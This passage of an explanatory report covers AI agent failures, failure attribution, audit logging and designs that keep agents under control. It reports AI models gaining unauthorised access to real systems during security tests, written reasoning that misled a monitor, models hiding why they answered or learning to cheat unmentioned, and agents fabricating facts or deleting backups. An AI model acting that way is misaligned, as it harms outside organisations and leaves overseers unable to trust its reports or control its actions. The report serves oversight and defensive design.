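Another group, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, made tasks progressively longer to see where agents begin to fail. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, with more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. They sort the failures into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
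|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Instruction | An agent has to put a block in a bowl of a different colour and chooses the matching one |
| False assumption | An agent writes database queries for a column that doesn't exist |
| Planning | An agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
| Forgetting | An agent adds a refurbished product to the basket, although the instruction to buy new is still in its context |
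| Accumulated errors | An agent bases all its reports on an early table that wrongly includes deleted records |
| Limited memory | An agent loses figures it has read because they no longer fit in the context |

As tasks got longer, success fell slowly at first and then sharply, but the length at which the sharp drop began depended on the kind of work. Web agents' success dropped sharply after only a few additions to the task, and the robots did much worse after even a small extension. Agents working with operating systems and databases held up longer. A step limit that is safe for one kind of work may therefore be too high for another.

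The study classes 72.5% of failures as problems that arise during the run, such as bad plans and accumulated errors, and attributes the other 27.5% to the agent's design, including its memory. This division is debatable because it counts false assumptions as a design problem and one run can fit several categories. The study also argues that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, but it plots success rates for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are too weak by current standards to settle that.

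A language model assigned the categories. On 40 runs, it agreed with one human expert at a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two human experts agreed at only 0.61. The model may therefore have matched one person's reading of the categories more closely than a standard that experts share.

Even a correct label may not identify the source of a failure. Wang and colleagues labeled 44 of the 95 runs "incorrect verification". Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a garbled handoff between agents, four with a misread result and two with a defective task description. A developer who knew only that the verifier had failed wouldn't know whether it should have checked a fact, a decision or the task itself.

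### Which step to blame

Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step responsible for a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test for it, Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs with human labels. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and 126 come from agent teams that CaptainAgent generated automatically.

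The labels name the decisive error. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, and call the changed run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the failure is attributed to the earliest one. *DCFA* (2026) argues that that mistake is the most useful one to identify when repairing a system, and contrasts this approach with work that looks for the start of a cascade or lists every error.

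The decisive error, the one that leads to the failure, can come after the agent's first mistake. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 3 and corrects it at step 5. At step 7 it writes a false assumption into its plan, and at step 12 it acts on that assumption. The decisive error is at step 7, but a reviewer may pick step 12, where the harm becomes visible. When Claude chose an earlier step than the one humans had labeled in the 95-run study, it was usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained a false assumption.

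The formal definition doesn't fully settle which step caused the failure, because it assumes that every action after the corrected one is also correct. Then correcting step 3 would also lead to success, so step 3 would count as the cause although it did no harm. A fairer test would let the same agent continue from the corrected step. But an agent's choices are partly random, so this test would measure a change in the chance of success, and several steps might each account for part of that change. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs.

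Three experts spent 84 hours in total on the Who&When labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first judgments. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. Models do much worse when asked to find the step:

| Test | What the model must find | Best exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Decisive error | 14.2% |
| LongRCA, 2026 | Root cause | 13.2% |
| TRAVERSE, 2026, software repair | First mistake | 26.8% |
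| TRAVERSE, 2026, command line | First mistake | 32.3% |

The Who&When result used GPT-4o, and random guessing would have scored about 11.6%. In LongRCA, which Wang and colleagues cite, the cause lies a median of 48 steps before the end of the run. Rahman and colleagues built the TRAVERSE benchmark from their annotated runs and tested six strong models on it, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy fell as runs grew longer. These results are better evidence about current models than the 2025 Who&When result, though newer models may do better. A small model trained on the annotations beat much larger ones, so some of the difficulty may come from a lack of suitable training.

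Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step. The best method on Who&When found the agent 53.5% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. Even weak attribution can be useful across many runs. On the Magentic-One failures, all three methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, so a developer would know which agent to examine first.

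However, some of those failures ended with a fault outside all the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs for error messages and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, or 45%, ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator for four of the 25 and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, for the other 21. That agent may well have made a real mistake earlier, but correcting it would not have saved the run if the filter had still stopped the orchestrator.

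### Models told they were in a simulation

A false belief can also come from the instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September and added a fourth incident.

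The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, in a run of nearly 1,900 actions. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, although much of what it saw suggested otherwise. When Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to other instances of the same model, those instances judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but during the run the model clearly described new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

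Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero after the first compaction. A second compaction raised it to about 30–40%, so what the harness keeps in a summary may change what a model treats as true.

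The false belief doesn't fully explain the harm. Anthropic reran parts of the record with stronger evidence that the systems were real. At one point in the record, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but it took the harmful action about as often as before. An unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan, though in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

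Part of the explanation may be that the model tended to continue whatever it was already doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems the test covered and varied how many turns the model took afterwards:

| Model turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The other models made different errors with similar outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of Anthropic's reruns from that point.

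In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements, and it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the configuration mistake. The models' written reasoning was in the record all along, but it was unreliable evidence of why they acted. One of Anthropic's newer automated monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled it into classifying the environment as simulated.

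Finding the incidents was difficult too. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the fourth incident, from January. A later search covered about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic made the assessment itself and relied heavily on language models to classify the evidence, but METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

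## What an audit needs and what agents' records leave out

An auditor has to find the step that went wrong, decide whether the system broke a rule, and determine who is responsible. Auditors often do this months later and for people who don't trust the company's own account, yet they depend on what the company recorded during the run.

### Five questions about one email

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. An auditor then has five questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

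| Question | What the record needs | A record that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The email's text and recipient, the database query and its result | "Email sent", with no text |
| In what context? | Blocked attempts, retries and approvals | Only the email that went out |
| Did it comply with the rules? | Every field that the rules mention | No field for approvals |
| Who was responsible? | The chain from a person to the agent and its tools | Only the last agent's name |
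| Can the evidence be trusted? | Protection against later changes | A table that anyone can edit |

In the paper, accountability means that someone can determine whether the system complied and who was responsible. Auditability means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this, and auditing is the work of determining it.

The context matters because the same email can have different histories. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first version, the agent changed the text, and an employee approved the second version. A log with only the database query and the final email would look like the log of an ordinary run. The auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had fixed a real problem or had just reworded the email to get past the check.

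A log can also list every action and still be of little use. In the refund run, it might name all four tools the agent called but omit the arguments, results, times and callers. Nian and colleagues would score this log 1.0 for coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear. But if an auditor needs all five fields to reconstruct a call, it would score only 0.2 for fidelity, the share of necessary fields that survive. And if the log contains no approval for the email, an auditor can't tell whether nobody approved it or the approval wasn't recorded.

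Responsibility often runs along a chain from a person to an agent, then to a second agent, a tool and an outside service, but the records can fail to separate the person from the first agent. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, warns that when an agent logs in with an employee's credentials, no one can tell from the audit logs which of the two acted. Its members report that private equity firms have given AI assistants access to their email and document systems in this way.

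A recorded approval doesn't show that anybody checked what they approved. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic whose assistant drafts follow-up plans for patients. After a cluster of delayed follow-ups, the clinic would need to know how often doctors had accepted drafts with hardly any changes, and which version of the assistant had been running. In many organisations, such details are scattered across vendors' documents, configuration files and email threads. The paper's proposed audit trail keeps model versions, settings and approvals together. It covers a model's lifecycle but not the tool calls of a single run, so an agent also needs a record of those calls.

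### One missing field

Software that checks a record against a rule can find that the run complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. Suppose a member of staff must approve any refund over £100 before the shop pays it. To check this, an auditor needs the amount, the approver's identity and the times of the approval and the payment. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can check the rule for any refund over £100, however many entries the log has.

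Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let *R* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let *F*₁ to *F*ₙ be the fields that survive in the record for each step that could provide evidence about it. A decision requires

*R* ⊆ *F*₁ ∪ *F*₂ ∪ … ∪ *F*ₙ

If a required field is missing from every step, it is also missing from the union, so the condition fails and the rule is undecidable. The paper concedes that this is "not a deep result", and the proof does little more than apply the definition. The result still has large practical effects, because a log usually has the same format for every run. If three of the shop's ten rules mention approvals, leaving the approval field out of the log means nobody can fully check those three rules for any run.

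The condition is too strict in some cases. A refund of £38 complies with the approval rule whether or not the log has an approval field, because the rule covers only larger refunds. The condition can also be too weak. If the software fills in the approval field for one large refund and leaves it blank for the next, the field appears in the union, but an auditor still can't tell whether the second refund complied.

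The proposition applies only to rules that software can check mechanically, such as "approval before payment". It doesn't cover a rule like "the email must not reveal who the customer is", because no field in the log records whether the email does. The agent in the email example may have broken such a rule, so even with a perfect log, a person or a model would have to read the email and judge it.

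### Protecting the record from changes

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, people can change entries without leaving a trace. At the second, an append-only log prevents deletion and reordering but has no cryptographic link between its entries. The third level links the entries with a hash chain, and the highest adds digital signatures.

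A hash function turns any text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for entry *r*ᵢ also covers the previous code:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

If someone changes the amount in the third entry from £380 to £38, *h*₃ changes, and so does every later code. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch. But someone who controls the whole log can edit the entry and recompute all the codes after it. To catch this, the auditor needs an independent copy of a later code, such as one the shop sends to an outside party every night. That copy would also show whether anyone had deleted entries from the end of the log.

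With a digital signature, an outsider can use a public key to check who signed a log entry. The shop shouldn't give the matching private key to the agent, or to staff whose actions the log covers, because they could use it to sign false entries.

None of this makes an entry true or a log complete. If the harness never recorded the blocked email, a signed chain without that entry would still pass every check. Signing an old log has limited value because someone may have edited it first.

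### What the measurements show

Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of measurements, all made with their own tools.

Nian and colleagues first scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, and got 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The findings are evidence of weak security in public agent code, but the scan didn't measure whether the projects' logs would support an audit. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with insecure tools is unlikely to keep trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect.

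It's also unclear how many of the findings are real defects. A later version of the tool produced 680 raw findings on another program, the assistant OpenClaw, and automatic sorting marked 615 as likely false alarms. Most came from permissions that OpenClaw's developers had granted on purpose. The share of false alarms may differ for the six projects, but only 134 of their 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The paper calls its result a lower bound, which seems too strong for a count of automated warnings.

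The second set tested Aegis, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs. Aegis can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review, and it writes each decision to a signed hash chain. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, and less than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A model call typically takes between one and 30 seconds, so the added delay isn't a good reason to keep poor logs. This is the most useful of the three results, though it doesn't include the cost of storing the records and protecting the private data in them.

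Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, but the set is so small that a filter that misses 6% of attacks would have about a one in 20 chance of doing the same. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which could be a nuisance in long runs. If false alarms are independent, about 21% of harmless 20-call runs would have at least one. Aegis records which agent made a call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

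In the third set, the researchers tried to work out which agent had written what after the logs were gone. Their method, which has to be in place before the run, uses a secret key to plant a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the key can look for these patterns later. With four to six agents working together, the method matched 82–87% of the tokens to the right agent. After the researchers removed every mark of the agents' identities, it scored 21.5–24.5%, while other methods scored at most 4.2%.

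The lower scores are hard to interpret. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17–25% of the time, so either the method did no better than chance or the measure requires more than naming the right agent. The measure is probably stricter, because the other methods scored very low. The method identifies only who wrote a piece of text. It can't recover a missing tool call or approval, so it couldn't show whether the email complied with the company's rules.

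Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited a working system and that they looked only at open-source software. Commercial agents may have better records that outsiders can't see.

### The case that over-agentic designs are hard to audit

The argument that over-agentic designs are hard to audit has four premises:

1. A reviewer can read a workflow's permitted order of steps in its code before any run, but an agent's order exists only in each run.
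2. Records contain what an agent did but not what each action relied on.
3. Agents produce more text than people can read.
4. The reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its actions.

In the refund example, the workflow's code always fetches the order and applies the refund rule before it makes a payment. Apart from bugs, an auditor can confirm this for every future run by reading the code once. An agent with the same tools might try the refund first, and a developer can't test every possible path, so an auditor has to check the sequence of steps in each run's record.

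If the rule is precise and the records have the necessary fields, a short program can check a million records to see whether an approval came before each large payment. But this only finds violations after they happen. To prevent them, the shop can put the rule inside the refund tool, where a reviewer can read it just as in a workflow. The premise therefore holds for the overall order of steps, but not for limits that code enforces.

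### What an action relied on

Suppose an auditor investigates the fraud report from the earlier refund example. The log shows that the harness loaded the customer's message, an order record and the agent's false note about the refund, and that the model then called the fraud tool. It doesn't show which of these inputs led to the call. Nian and colleagues point out that agent logs in general don't record such links, so a reader has to infer how the steps depend on each other.

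Provenance is the recorded link from a piece of information to where it came from and what it influenced. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, treats provenance as a graph that connects pieces of information with actions. It distinguishes information that influenced an action from information that supports the action by giving a good reason for it. In the shop's case, the note may have influenced the fraud report but didn't support it, because the note was the model's own mistaken conclusion. If the shop had stored the note's origin with it, the staff would have known that it wasn't based on any payment record.

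A harness can automatically record the exact text of the context at each step and which tool returned each part, but it can't directly determine which parts the model used. If every step can draw on all the earlier ones, a run of *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, which is 10 for five steps and 190 for 20. In the refund workflow, the call that drafts the reply receives only the customer's message, the order record and the decision, so the auditor has three possible influences to consider and can find them in the code. Identifying which inputs the model used is a problem for every model call, but it gets worse as the context grows.

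Tools for recording provenance are still immature. None of the benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests the complete chain of links, and few of the systems it covers are reported to have any protection against tampering. The survey isn't exhaustive, and no second person independently checked its ratings.

### Replaying a run

Replay can mean playing back a recorded run or running the model again. Playback uses the stored outputs of the model and its tools, so an auditor with a complete record can see what was in the context at each step. Running the model again can also test what caused an action. To find out whether the note led to the fraud report, the shop could restore the context from just before the report, remove the note and see what the model does.

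One rerun proves little because the model's choices are partly random. If the agent reported the customer in 60% of reruns with the note and 30% without it, the shop would need about 40 reruns with the note and 40 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need simulated tools so that the agent didn't report the customer again. The reruns would have to use the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired.

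Getting exactly the same output is harder still, because the server's batch size can change the output even with greedy decoding. At the rate Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, a 1,000-token output would be identical only about 15% of the time. Playback avoids this problem because it doesn't call the model, which is a good reason to store full outputs and not just the settings that produced them.

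### A thousand hours of reading

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs a day, each with 20 steps of 1,000 tokens. It produces 20 million tokens a day, or about 15 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 1,000 hours, a day's work for 125 people. A workflow with two model calls of the same length per run would produce a tenth as much text, but that is still too much for most companies to read.

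A model could read all of the agent's records. One pass would cost $200 a day at $10 per million tokens, the price that fits Sumner's bill for Bun. Suppose one run in 1,000 breaks a rule, and the model flags 90% of those runs and 1% of the others. It would flag about 11 runs a day, which a person could read in 11 hours.

This answers much, but not all, of the worry about volume. The reviewing model would still miss one bad run in ten, and nobody would know which. The real miss rate may be higher, since even strong models usually fail to find the first wrong step in a failed run. Anthropic's first search of its security tests also missed one of four serious incidents. If the reviewer is the same model as the agent, it may misread the evidence in the same way.

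### Stated reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not explain why they acted. ASIS International's *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box*, a guide for security professionals, argues that ordinary logs capture only the "what" and recommends recording the agent's reasoning as the "why".

In experiments from 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions and looked for cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. In most of these cases, the model's written reasoning didn't mention the hint, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have been wrong about why the model gave that answer.

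More encouragingly, OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. But when OpenAI penalised the model for writing about its plans to cheat, the model often learned to cheat without mentioning them. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, so a company's record may not contain the original text.

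The 2026 security incidents are another reason to be cautious about written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but this didn't fully explain why it attacked a real system. Written reasoning can still help an auditor decide where to look. An auditor should take it seriously when a model writes that it is about to break a rule, but shouldn't rule out a problem just because the model gives an innocent explanation.

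### Agents compared with single calls and people

A loop can be easier to audit than a single model call because its tool calls expose some of the intermediate work, even if the model chooses the calls. If the shop put all its files into one context and asked whether to refund the customer, the record would contain a very long input and a one-word answer. An agent that looks up the order and then the payments leaves two queries and two results, which an auditor can compare with the databases.

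This is a good argument for using an agent instead of one opaque call, but not instead of a fixed workflow that makes the same lookups, because the workflow records the same queries and results in an order the auditor already knows.

Human work often leaves a worse record than either an agent or code. An employee who refuses a refund might write only "not eligible", and people can be wrong about why they did something. If the alternative to an agent is a person, the agent may well be easier to audit, although only the person can answer for the decision and face consequences. But this comparison doesn't justify an over-agentic design, because by definition code could do the same job equally well.

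The premise about volume is the weakest of the four, because programs can check precise rules and models can screen the rest. The premise about order holds wherever code doesn't enforce the relevant limit. Missing provenance and unreliable reasons are problems for every model call, but they matter more in an agent because the model makes more of the decisions. An over-agentic design adds these difficulties without any benefit. An agent that finds a returned payment nobody had planned for is also harder to audit than a workflow, but finding the payment is useful.

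### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but a shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count. Under *Article 12*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

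The article lists minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Article 12 doesn't mention tool arguments, provenance or protection against tampering, so a log could satisfy its wording and still lack the information needed to answer some of the five questions.

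These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and set new dates. Logging becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

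Providers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Six months may be too short for some investigations, because a problem can come to light late. One of Anthropic's security incidents, which weren't high-risk uses under the Act, happened in January, and Anthropic disclosed it only in September. A company that deleted its records after six months might have had nothing left to search.

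Companies also have little official guidance on what an adequate log looks like. If they follow a harmonised European standard, the law presumes that they comply with the requirement it covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems has appeared so far, and it covers quality management.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on how to identify agents. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking companies how they might identify agents and what information each identity should include. The project would also examine logs that trace an action to the agent and then to the person who gave it authority, according to Biometric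 Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The work is still at an early stage. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, from late October 2026, is only the second post in NIST's series on agent identity.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes in *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) that each agent have its own short-lived identity, tied to facts that others can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model. Other systems would check this identity at every critical operation. An auditor could then use the logs to distinguish the agent's actions from those of the employee it works for and to tell which version of the agent had acted.

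*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, including collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. If an agent breaks those limits because it follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, the event doesn't count, since the attacker directed it. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator has to know what the model had read and whether that text influenced the action, but ordinary logs don't record that influence.

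## Designs that leave fewer decisions to the model

Developers can make an agent easier to test and audit by moving some of its decisions into code. Most of the refund agent's decisions can move, because nearly every request needs the same records and the shop already has a written refund rule. The shop still needs the model to read customers' messages and handle cases the rule doesn't cover.

### The refund agent, redesigned

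A less agentic version could work like this:

1. The customer picks the order from a menu, and code fetches the order and its payments.
2. A model call reads the message and fills in a form with one line per item: what is wrong, and whether the customer wants a refund, a replacement or something else.
3. Code applies the fixed workflow's refund rule to each line and pays at once where the rule allows it.
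4. Everything else goes to an agent that can read orders and payments, send a payout form, and propose a refund or replacement. After eight steps, code passes the case to staff.
5. A member of staff approves any refund of £100 or more before code pays it.
6. A model call drafts the reply, and code checks the amount in it.

Order 4417 fails the rule at step 3 because it has had an earlier refund, which the bank returned. The agent then starts with the returned payment in its context, so it only has to send the payout form. The original agent made four tool calls, including an attempt to pay twice.

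| Decision | Original agent | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Which records to fetch first | Model | Code |
| What the customer wants | Model | Model, on a fixed form |
| Whether an ordinary refund is due | Model | Code |
| What to do when the rule doesn't fit | Model | Model, with few tools and eight steps |
| Whether to pay £100 or more | Model | Staff |

The shop loses some flexibility. If a customer picks the wrong order from the menu, the original agent might detect the mistake and look for the right one. The new design can do this only if the form has a field for it, so somebody has to think of the case in advance. Customers with large refunds wait longer, and a mistake in the rule affects everyone it covers. Switching to a better model will also improve less of the system.

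Nobody has tested this exact design. The closest comparison is the online shop in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, where a fixed workflow and a loop solved about the same share of cases. The better reasons for the redesign are therefore cost and control.

### Narrow tools and permissions

A general tool leaves the model many ways to go wrong. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns news into podcasts and finishes by opening a pull request, a proposal to add files to a project on GitHub. At first an agent opened the pull request using GitHub's general set of MCP tools. It chose among them inconsistently, guessed arguments and looked for files in a branch that didn't exist yet. Longer instructions didn't make it stable.

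The team then gave the agent a single tool with typed arguments, such as the repository, branch and file name. This worked better, but the model was still copying values that the program already had. The team ultimately recommends calling the function from ordinary code. This is one team's account of one program, but opening the pull request involved no decision that needed a model.

The shop's refund tool can be just as narrow. If it takes only an item from the order, code can look up the price, and the model can't get the amount wrong. However, each new kind of request may need a new tool.

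Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage when the model still chooses badly. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" had administrator rights, which its task didn't require. The shop could give its agent a temporary credential that works only for order 4417, so a wrong order number can't affect another customer.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar restrictions from interviews with teams that run agents. One agent investigates faults in a live system but can only read it, and engineers act on its reports. Another has the same access as the employee using it. Some agents make changes in a sandbox, where code checks them before they go live. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability.

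### Step and spending limits

A step limit stops an agent that keeps repeating the same steps, but it doesn't cap the cost, because one step may process a hundred times as much text as another. A spending limit caps the cost directly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends setting one in OpenAI's Codex for day-long tasks, since a runaway task can use up the user's whole token allowance.

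A third kind of limit stops a run that is making no progress. A rule that ended the Alex Turner run after five turns of waiting would have prevented the other 76.

Any limit will also stop some runs that would have succeeded. The shop can estimate how many from its records. If 99% of successful runs finish within seven steps, a limit of eight will stop very few of them. Bai and colleagues also found that agents tend to spend the most on tasks they never solve, so much of the work a limit prevents would have been wasted. When a run reaches its limit, the harness should show staff what the agent has already done and mark the case as unfinished.

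### Approval before irreversible actions

Asking a person before every action is slow, and few actions need it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents and classed only 0.8% of them as irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Claude did the classifying, so the figure is approximate. At that rate, a person who approved only irreversible actions would see one request for every 125 actions, or about one for every six runs of 20 actions each.

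People who see many approval requests stop reading them. Claude Code used to ask before each command by default, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

A test with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Willison writes that one request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. According to the website Hyrax, the testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over the session. In August 2026, Anthropic made this automatic review the default on most of its plans.

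Anthropic has an interest in the result, and paid testers may be less careful than developers protecting their own files, but the gap is very large. If the testers and the classifier made mistakes independently, having both review every command would catch 90.5% of the dangerous ones, barely more than the classifier alone.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its single requests. Hyrax takes this to mean users read plans carefully, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. In the redesigned refund system, staff would see only the large refunds, with the order, the payments and the agent's reason on one screen. The shop could also copy the test by occasionally adding a refund that breaks the rule and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

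### Checks against the environment

An agent can be confidently wrong about what has happened, so something else should check. Wang and colleagues had their annotator, Claude, judge which controls could have caught the error in each of their 95 failed runs:

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use | 74% |
| A precise statement of the task and its limits, fixed before the run | 67% |
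| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule that ends stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

The figures in the table are judgements based on old records, as nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. They also don't include false alarms on good runs. A separate judge may do worse in practice than the table suggests, because it could receive the evidence and still miss it.

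The most direct remedy was most often to record sources, mainly for invented facts. In the shop, code could reject the note "Refund received, customer claimed again" unless it pointed to a payment record.

Checking the environment can take little effort. After each refund, an ordinary scheduled program could check with the payment company whether the money had arrived, and check again a few days later, long after the agent's run has ended. For order 4417, this would have found the returned payment before the customer had to complain.

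### Re-grounding every nine steps

An agent can also return to a reliable source, such as the order database, at regular intervals. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call this re-grounding and recommend it about every nine steps. They assume that an error's influence shrinks by a constant factor β at each step, so that β^*k* of it remains after *k* steps. It falls to a threshold ε when

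*k* = ln ε / ln β

With β = 0.7 and ε = 0.05, this gives 8.4, which rounds up to nine.

The formula measures how long an error takes to fade by itself, which is a strange basis for deciding when to check. If β were 0.9, errors would last longer, yet the formula would give a wait of 29 steps. The value of 0.7 also reflects the design of the experiment. Fan and colleagues made each new question depend on earlier ones with probability 0.7, then measured a decay rate of 0.68 to 0.71. They used three small models and tools that returned stored answers. Their main experiments varied the length of the runs and the strength of the dependence, but not how often the agent re-grounded.

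The paper's main theorem is about how errors add up. Each step gets a distortion score between 0 and 1 for how far the answer departs from the facts, and the total after *T* steps is the sum of these scores. The proof uses a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. The best forecast of the final total, updated after every step, is a sequence of this kind. If no step can move the forecast by more than *c*, then with 95% probability the total exceeds its average by less than

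*c* √(2*T* ln 20)

This margin grows with the square root of the number of steps, so in long runs it becomes small compared with the total. The bound gives very little information about short runs. For ten steps, the margin is at least 7.7, because the theorem's *c* is at least 1. The measured average was about 5 and the total can't exceed 10, so the bound rules nothing out. Fan and colleagues also say that their result excludes exponential growth in errors, but that follows largely from their assumption that each error's influence fades.

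That assumption fails for some real errors. A false note in the shop's memory is as harmful in a month as it is today, and Claude Mythos 5 kept believing for hundreds of actions that it was in a simulation. In Anthropic's reruns of that incident, a reminder of the test's limits lost much of its effect after a single turn. Re-grounding therefore seems better just before a consequential action than after a set number of steps.

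### Safe retries and compensating actions

An agent that retries a payment after a lost confirmation may pay twice. Code can handle the retry more safely:

1. Before paying, code creates an identifier from the order, the item and an attempt number, and saves it outside the agent's own state.
2. Code sends the payment with this identifier.
3. If no reply comes, code asks the payment company whether it has a payment with that identifier.
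4. If there is none, code sends the same request again with the same identifier.

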